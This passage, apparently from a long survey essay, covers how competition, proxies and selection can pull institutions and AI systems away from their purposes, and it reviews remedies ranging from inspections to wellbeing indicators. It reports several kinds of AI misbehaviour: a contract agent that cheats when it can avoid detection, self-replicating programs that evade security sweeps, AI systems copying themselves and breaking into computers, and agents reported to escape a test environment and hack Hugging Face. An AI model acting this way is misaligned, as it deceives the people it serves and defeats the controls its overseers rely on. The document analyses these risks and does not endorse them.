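He defined "goodness" loosely, insisting only that it does not mean the same as power. His examples include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He also defined "competition" loosely, as agents struggling over something scarce, trying different strategies, and using what they win to win more. Two rocks are not competing when they collide and the bigger one survives, and a card game decided purely by luck is not a good example either.

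Carlsmith separates the people or machines that do the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children, for example, use someone else's labour to serve their own values. He expects people to become uncompetitive at almost every job, but AI could still compete on their behalf. The long-run question is then whether serving human values makes an AI less competitive.

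The fish farms are an example of a *negative-sum* contest, which leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative would. An arms race is another, if both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. Agreements to limit such contests are hard to enforce, but no participant wants the waste for its own sake. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic that better technology for making and keeping commitments will help.

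### Copying the winner

Carlsmith's harder problem is that good values might lose even if nobody wasted anything. The *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, implies that they need not lose, because agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and use the resources they gain for their own ends. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in exactly the same way as an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, and differ only in how they finally use them.

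Under this assumption, the group that likes music and holidays can put them off, reinvest everything and still own half the wealth after 500 years. If it takes a century to notice the danger and only then reinvests everything, its share stays at 27.7 per cent.

This is a poor strategy for people who live about eighty years. The group would give up holidays for twenty generations, and it could never safely start spending unless the competition ended. The strategy makes more sense for long-lived AI systems acting for people, especially if growth will eventually reach a physical limit and owners can defend what they have.

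### Values that can't wait

The assumption also fails if a rival's strategy works only for someone with the rival's values. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose such an agent reaches a galaxy and burns all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, could not copy this strategy without destroying what it wanted to use. It also could not negotiate a slower race, because the locust-like agent likes racing.

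Carlsmith points out that a person or system can come to want a means for its own sake, and that this may be an advantage in competition. Weber described a similar change in his account of Benjamin Franklin, in which earning money became an end in itself. Competition might therefore push values gradually towards growth, even if nobody started out wanting only growth.

Good values could be a disadvantage in several less exotic ways:

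- An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that doesn't.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny, so that anyone who copied it would already have caused the harm they wanted to avoid.
- An agent that protects human beings has to defend fragile bodies, while its rival may have nothing so easy to attack.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
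- An agent that stops to think may lose to one that acts at once, even if the hasty agent would regret its actions on reflection.

How much this matters depends on unknown facts, such as whether a settled galaxy is easy to defend. If it is, a latecomer with good values could keep what it had. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and therefore estimated that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. These are guesses, but they illustrate how an advantage in speed need not lead to total victory.

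Carlsmith adds that there may be no single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection may never produce a lasting winner.

### If success stopped depending on values

The selection argument would no longer apply if values and competitive success *decoupled*, so that an agent's values no longer affected how well it competed. This might happen if one government or AI system became powerful enough to end serious competition. It might also happen with many competitors, if each could copy any winning strategy and design successors that shared its values exactly. Agents with different values would then keep roughly the shares of wealth they had when the decoupling happened, whether their values were good or bad.

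The difficult part is ensuring that successors share the original values. Suppose our music-loving group reinvests everything but relies on AI systems that design their own replacements. Checking each replacement's values costs 0.1 per cent of the group's wealth a year, so the group grows at 4.9 per cent a year while its rival grows at 5 per cent. After 500 years the group still has 38 per cent of the total wealth, but after 5,000 years it has less than 1 per cent.

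The group could save money by not checking whether its successors share its values. But if 0.5 per cent of its wealth passed each year to successors with other aims, only about 4 per cent of the total would still serve the original values after 500 years, so checking is clearly better for the group. A rival that would accept any powerful successor doesn't need to check, and Carlsmith lists this indifference to changing values among the possible competitive advantages.

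AI could also make checking easier. A human family can't inspect its heirs' motives or restore an earlier version of them, but an AI system might be able to do something similar with its copies. If checking used few enough resources, the disadvantage might not matter before growth reached its limits. But AI systems may change their own designs far more radically than families change, which would leave more to check. Designers don't yet know how to guarantee that a successor will keep the original system's values through such changes.

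If selection does continue, it will also work against some of the values people fear. An AI devoted to paperclips would have to guard that aim as carefully as the group guards its love of music. Every paperclip it made before the competition ended would slow it down.

### Competition also produced kindness

Competition doesn't always reward the meanest strategy. Natural selection produced human beings, who love their children, keep promises and enjoy music. Suppose honest traders' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year because they can lend to one another without hiring guards, while the wealth of cheats who can't trust anyone grows by 4 per cent. By the same calculation as in the table at the start of this section, the honest traders own 72 per cent of the wealth after a century.

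Biologists explain much of this cooperation by kinship and reciprocity. An animal that helps its relatives helps spread the genes they share, and one that helps a neighbour may get help in return. Neither explanation covers helping strangers who have nothing to offer. People have sometimes extended their concern to such strangers, but our treatment of other animals is a discouraging precedent for how a more powerful species might treat us.

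Carlsmith is similarly unsure how bleak a world of locust-like agents would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might have to keep learning to stay ahead of each other. If any mind that models itself is conscious, their world would be full of conscious beings. It might also be varied, like an ecosystem. He is more doubtful that it would contain beauty or love, since a missile can work perfectly without being beautiful, and agents that cooperate only for profit have no reason to cooperate with those too weak to be useful. He concludes that such a world could be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to risk it.

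### Wolves or dogs

Most of this is about the distant future, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection could soon shape AI systems in dangerous ways. Selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

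AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Generations can also follow one another very quickly.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to. For example, two AI agents might negotiate contracts for rival firms, one instructed never to break the law and the other instructed not to get caught. They would do equally well on 990 contracts out of 1,000, but the second agent could cheat safely on the other ten. It would bring in more money, so other firms would copy it. Hendrycks thinks kinship and reciprocity would not restrain such systems for long, because AIs would not be our relatives and would eventually stop needing our help.

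In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. Natural selection produces selfish animals when nobody chooses which of them reproduce, but people choose which AI systems to develop and release. If customers and regulators reject deceitful systems, deceit is a disadvantage. In the contract example, a large enough fine and a good chance of detection would make the honest agent more profitable.

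Boudry and Friederich compare AI with air travel, where companies competed fiercely and flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. The American airline Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. But passengers hear about plane crashes, while a firm's customers may never learn that its AI misled them. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its inner workings are obscure. They also warn that a domesticated AI system may not be safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

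*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) makes a similar distinction. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the standards and control which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, systems copy themselves in an open environment and nobody sets the standards. Even very simple programs have evolved cheating and parasitism under these conditions. In *Tierra*, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, and then other programs evolved to exploit those parasites.

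Müller and colleagues think the comparison with dogs is too reassuring. Selecting AI for intelligence may make it better at escaping its developers' control, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that an organism doesn't need to be intelligent to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent animals.

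Imperfect control can make matters worse, as it does when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Suppose a million copies of a self-replicating program are on the internet, and ten of them can evade a security tool that removes 99.9 per cent of the others in each sweep. About 1 per cent of the surviving copies are evasive after one sweep, and about 90 per cent after two. If the survivors then multiply, the tool will be nearly useless against their descendants.

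Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts this account of programs that reproduce by themselves, but denies that today's AI is close to doing so. He notes that chess computers have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is limited evidence, because a chess program can't write code or rent a server. Müller and colleagues also pointed out that copying and modifying AI is cheap, so many users and hobbyists now decide which versions spread, and some platforms will select for engagement. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one, and that any harm comes from what those people want. His answer only partly addresses the worry about lost purposes, because Facebook's managers also chose their engagement measure, and political parties adapted to it in ways the managers had not intended.

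In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so. They accepted that evolution had not produced this behaviour, but thought it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argued that developers judge complex systems mainly by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders had always judged animals by their behaviour, without understanding their genes. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might know what it is being selected for. Readers of the essay pointed to the recent case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The case shows that agents can get past their developers' controls, but not that they were selected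 for escaping over many generations.

The distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to apply until someone defines where one ends and the other begins. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing both what an AI model can do and whether the model and the software around it can evolve as a combined system. Both sides in the *PNAS* exchange already support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, but Boudry expects someone to release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. He predicts a long arms race between obedient and escaped AI, like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses. Obedient AI would contain the damage only if it could keep up with escaped AI while still following human rules that escaped AI would ignore.

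## What can keep a large system tied to its purpose?

An arms race between obedient and escaped AI would be a desperate remedy. Theorists and governments have less drastic remedies for systems that drift from their purpose more slowly, and decades of evidence support some of them.

### Consistent choices

Decision theorists, who study rational choice formally, advise people to maximise some measure of value. Any measure simple enough to write down leaves things out, so Neth considers whether we could manage without one. Decision theorists have proved that people whose preferences obey certain axioms behave as if they were maximising a measure of value, even if nobody could state it. One such axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A health minister could therefore try to choose consistently without writing down a formula for good care.

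But a minister who always preferred shorter recorded waits, whatever happened to the patients, would satisfy the axioms. Neth points out that an AI system that killed everyone might satisfy them too. Having the system learn people's preferences doesn't solve the problem, because working out exactly what people prefer is as hard as finding the right measure.

### A moving target

A ministry could instead change its proxy before the proxy does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed proxy can drive whatever it omits to a minimum, and they also described an ideal way to change the proxy in stages. At each stage, the proxy covers only the feature where extra resources would do the most good and the feature where losing some would do the least harm, while all other features stay the same.

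Suppose a hospital provides prompt treatment, follow-up care and pain relief, and one level of each is worth the same to patients. A service at level *n* uses 2^*n* units of resources, and the hospital has 28 units to divide.

| | Prompt treatment | Follow-up care | Pain relief | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| After a target for prompt treatment and pain relief | 3.32 | 3 | 3.32 | 9.64 |
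| Best possible | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 9.67 |

At the start, extra money would do the most good in pain relief, and prompt treatment could most easily give some up. The ministry sets a target that counts these two services equally and holds follow-up care at 3. Managers do best on this target by splitting 20 units of resources equally between the two services. Extra money would now do the most good in follow-up care, so the ministry includes follow-up care in the next target, and the hospital moves closer to the best state.

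Neth objects that the ministry would need to know what each service was worth at every stage and keep follow-up care steady without setting a target for it. A ministry that could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. Real organisations usually act only once a proxy's faults are obvious, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks.

### Knowing when to stop

Neth's most modest remedy is to pursue a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. People only have to notice whether value is rising or falling, not measure it exactly. This won't necessarily lead to the best outcome, and a bad proxy may do harm from the start, but stopping limits the damage.

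The remedy works only if someone can tell that things are getting worse and can also act. Decline is hard to detect when the damage takes years to appear or has several possible causes. If deaths at a hospital rise during a flu outbreak, a minister can't easily work out whether the waiting-time target contributed. Acting can be hard too. Neth notes that an institution may have legal reasons to continue with a failing proxy, and that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

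Often the people who can tell that a system is losing its purpose are not the people who can change it. At the English hospital where eye patients went blind, staff recorded the harm, but ministers had set the target. Facebook's data scientists found that giving heavy weight to shares was spreading false and abusive posts, but Zuckerberg decided how much to change the weighting.

### Surprise visits and separate measures

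Using several measures makes it harder to neglect one goal for another, but Neth warns that a set of proxies can still omit whatever nobody can measure. England's star ratings, for example, did not capture the delayed follow-up appointments. A separate measure with no reward attached may be more useful, as the American national test was when used to check schools' own results.

Bevan and Hood also recommended making the assessment of English public services less predictable, so that managers would find it harder to prepare. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied unannounced inspections in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (2017). Among older patients admitted during the week of an inspection, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. Care apparently improved slightly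 while the inspectors were there, then worsened again. But in a Danish trial that Lars Ehlers and colleagues published the same year, inspectors found no more faults on unannounced visits than on announced ones.

Who pays an inspector may matter more than whether the inspection is a surprise. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment Esther Duflo and colleagues described in 2013, the regulator assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

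### Making agencies expire

A *sunset clause* closes an agency, or ends a law, on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. The defenders of a useless agency must then organise to keep it open, whereas normally its critics must organise to close it.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for American state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had such laws within a few years. According to Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of the states, about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because reviews took too much time and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law. Since 1977, it has abolished more than 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 others elsewhere.

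Sunset reviews often fail when a small group has much to lose. Many of these reviews cover the boards that license occupations such as hairdressing. In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Licensed workers attend the reviews to defend a rule that keeps competitors out, but customers don't attend over a slightly more expensive haircut. A sunset clause guarantees a decision about whether an agency should survive, but the people the agency serves may have little say in it.

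### The largest proxy

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year, is the most influential proxy. Simon Kuznets, who helped design America's national income accounts, warned in 1934 that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income." *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, repeats this warning and argues that governments now use GDP to measure well-being, which it was never meant to do. In Northern America, for example, GDP per head grew strongly from 2000, but healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the Covid-19 pandemic.

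GDP is a reasonable proxy for some things. The expert group credits growth with helping to pay for schools and health systems. Emerging Europe's *Beyond the bottom line* cites research in which life satisfaction rises with GDP per head in nearly every comparison between countries. That is a reason to keep GDP among the measures, though it doesn't show that more growth would make a rich country happier.

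The group proposes to publish 31 other indicators alongside it. They include life satisfaction, loneliness, low birth weight, the wealth of the richest 1 per cent and the state of forests and soils. But a list of indicators can't show whether the country is better off overall if loneliness falls while air pollution rises.

A single headline number would be easier to use, but the group could not agree on one. One option was to adjust household income for inequality. The group did not settle on a formula, but a simple version would be:

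adjusted income = average income × (1 − Gini index) ÷ (1 − reference Gini index)

The Gini index is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. With a reference value of 0.4, a country with an average income of $30,000 and a Gini index of 0.5 scores $25,000. A country with an average income of $25,000 and an index of 0.3 scores higher, at about $29,200. The result depends on how much one dislikes inequality, and statisticians can't settle that.

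Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use. The UN (2026) reports that some want none, some want a few and others want a single index. As of 10 November, member states were holding consultations that should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### Did better indicators change any decisions?

New Zealand offers the best evidence that well-being measures can keep a large system tied to its purpose. Its Treasury developed such measures, and Labour-led governments used them in five "wellbeing budgets" from 2019 to 2023, the first under Jacinda Ardern. The Treasury's evidence on well-being helped the government choose priorities for the 2019 budget, which committed NZ$1.9 billion to mental health.

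The indicators probably influenced that choice, but a Labour government might have spent the money anyway. For *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*, Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025) interviewed 22 people from central government about why it had adopted these budgets. At least 90 per cent stressed politics, direction from within government and the international policy environment. The New Zealand Initiative, a free-market think tank, complained in *Delivering Wellbeing* that the 2019 budget gave little sign of weighing costs against benefits for its larger items, and few details of how the government would find out which mental health services worked.

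In 2024 a new coalition government shifted its focus to fiscal responsibility, and according to Emerging Europe, the finance minister said the wellbeing budget would not return. The Treasury would still report the indicators.

Results elsewhere are weaker. *Amplifying beyond-GDP indicator initiatives* (Dethier and Roman, 2026) compares eight national schemes and concludes that such indicators still have only a limited role in core policymaking. A 2015 French law required an annual report on ten new indicators for parliament to debate, but the requirement ended in 2018. *Societal Wellbeing Indicators in National Policy Development* (Corlet Walker, Druckman and Cattaneo, 2020) found little evidence that officials working on well-being widely used alternative indicators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that new indicators can become "just another report".

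Dethier and Roman note that GDP, unlike rival indicators, affects how much money countries receive from some European Union funds and how many votes they have at the International Monetary Fund. Well-being indicators would matter more if money or votes depended on them, but governments would then have a reason to manipulate them. One of the UN group's 31 indicators is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road. A government that needed a better score could build roads past the villages that were cheapest to reach, even if no one there had a vehicle.

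### Enough instead of more

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to change what the economy is for as well as how governments measure it. They argue that we can hardly expect companies competing for growth and profit to build AI that serves human well-being. They belong to the *post-growth* school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth as a goal.

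Their alternative is *satisficing*, or reaching an adequate level of several things without pushing any to an extreme. They would judge progress with the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things like health, education and energy, and its outer ring marks how much pressure the planet can bear. Governments would use AI to bring everyone into the space between the rings.

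For a hospital, satisficing would mean adequate waiting times, follow-up care and pain relief. Managers could not sacrifice pain relief to keep shortening waits, which removes much of the danger of maximising a single proxy. But satisficing protects only the goals someone has thought to include, and thresholds create their own problems, as they did for English ambulance services and Chicago's weakest pupils. O'Neill and colleagues say satisficing means more than stopping at the minimum, but an official under pressure may stop there.

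They also propose limits on data centres' energy use, public or non-profit ownership of the main AI companies, and either a basic income or a guaranteed job for people whose work AI takes over. An energy limit is hard to evade with accounting tricks because electricity is easy to meter. Non-profit ownership would remove shareholder pressure, but the polio foundation and the Townsend movement show that non-profits also look for ways to survive.

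Hayek would ask who decides what is enough, and O'Neill and colleagues answer that citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies should. A harder problem is that a country choosing "enough" might lose ground to one choosing growth, as in the earlier example of two groups with different savings rates. O'Neill and colleagues recognise the race between AI companies and suggest developing AI internationally, perhaps in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Rivals would have to agree to this before either had won.

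### People set the aims and AI does the work

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) is about how people might direct large groups of AI agents. It begins with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided tasks. Together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, including some that nobody had asked for.

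Törnberg proposes that people decide what a group of agents should work on and which risks are acceptable, while the agents choose their own methods. In science, a public body might offer a reward for progress on a disease and let AI researchers compete for it. Other rules would help people check the results:

- Whoever submits AI-written papers must also supply reviews of other papers.
- Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, use different AI models, so that they are less likely to share the same errors.
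- Reviewers assess whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important.
- Each paper's standing can change as others repeat the work or find mistakes.

He accepts that these rules could go wrong. Operators might, for example, trade favourable reviews or pursue the reward instead of real discoveries. He wants to test the rules by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. He also runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that already uses several of the rules. Such tests could show whether agents stick to the aims people set, but not whether the aims are good or whether the right people chose them. Human authority also means little if people lack the resources to check what the agents have done.

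Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe more generally what it takes to stay in charge. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Drawing partly on cybernetics, they list four requirements, which the town hospital's ministry can illustrate:

- *Someone can set goals and change them.* The ministry can replace the eighteen-week target.
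- *Feedback works.* The ministry can observe what is happening, decide what to do and then do it.
- *There is enough variety of response.* A ministry that can only dismiss managers will struggle if hospitals have twenty different ways to distort their figures.
- *The parts have compatible goals.* The surgeons' bonuses don't reward them for avoiding difficult cases.

AI can weaken control without taking any itself, by producing more than people can handle. Chin and colleagues give the examples of fake evidence flooding courts and fake papers flooding journals. Institutions can respond by increasing their own capacity or by reducing what reaches them, as STOC did when it limited authors to five papers. Their framework helps find an institution's weak point, but it doesn't measure how often any particular repair works.

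Control also depends on whose goals we mean. A hospital's managers can meet all four requirements for control even if its patients meet none of them, so a well-controlled system may still fail the people it is meant to serve.

### Which losses the remedies can prevent

The remedies differ in how well they guard against the three routes to a lost purpose.

| Remedy | A proxy replaces the goal | Survival replaces the goal | People drop out |
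|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Changing the target | Helps if someone notices the fault | Little effect | Little effect |
| Stopping when things get worse | Helps if the same people can tell and act | Fails if those people need the organisation to continue | Works only while people still have power |
| Independent inspection and separate measures | Helps with anything inspectors can observe | Can expose it | Can expose it |
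| Sunset clauses | Little effect | Force a decision | Little effect |
| Alternatives to GDP | Show where growth and well-being diverge | Little effect | Can expose it |
| Satisficing, resource limits and shared ownership | Reduce the pressure to maximise | Little effect | Shared ownership could give people income |
| Human priorities for AI | Help if people can check the work | Little effect | Keep a formal say for people |

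The last column is the weakest. The UN group's indicators would help reveal the problem, but only if governments read them together. In the invented village where ten households end up with all the income, a government that looked only at average household income would see no change, even though the poverty rate had risen from zero to 90 per cent.

People who notice a problem also need the power to respond to it. Most of these remedies rely on a government that has reasons to listen to its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those reasons to weaken as AI replaces workers, soldiers and taxpayers. People would therefore find it easier to win shares in AI companies or a legal right to an income while employers and governments still need them. Those rights would still depend on later governments honouring them, and on rival countries not gaining a decisive advantage by refusing to grant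 them.
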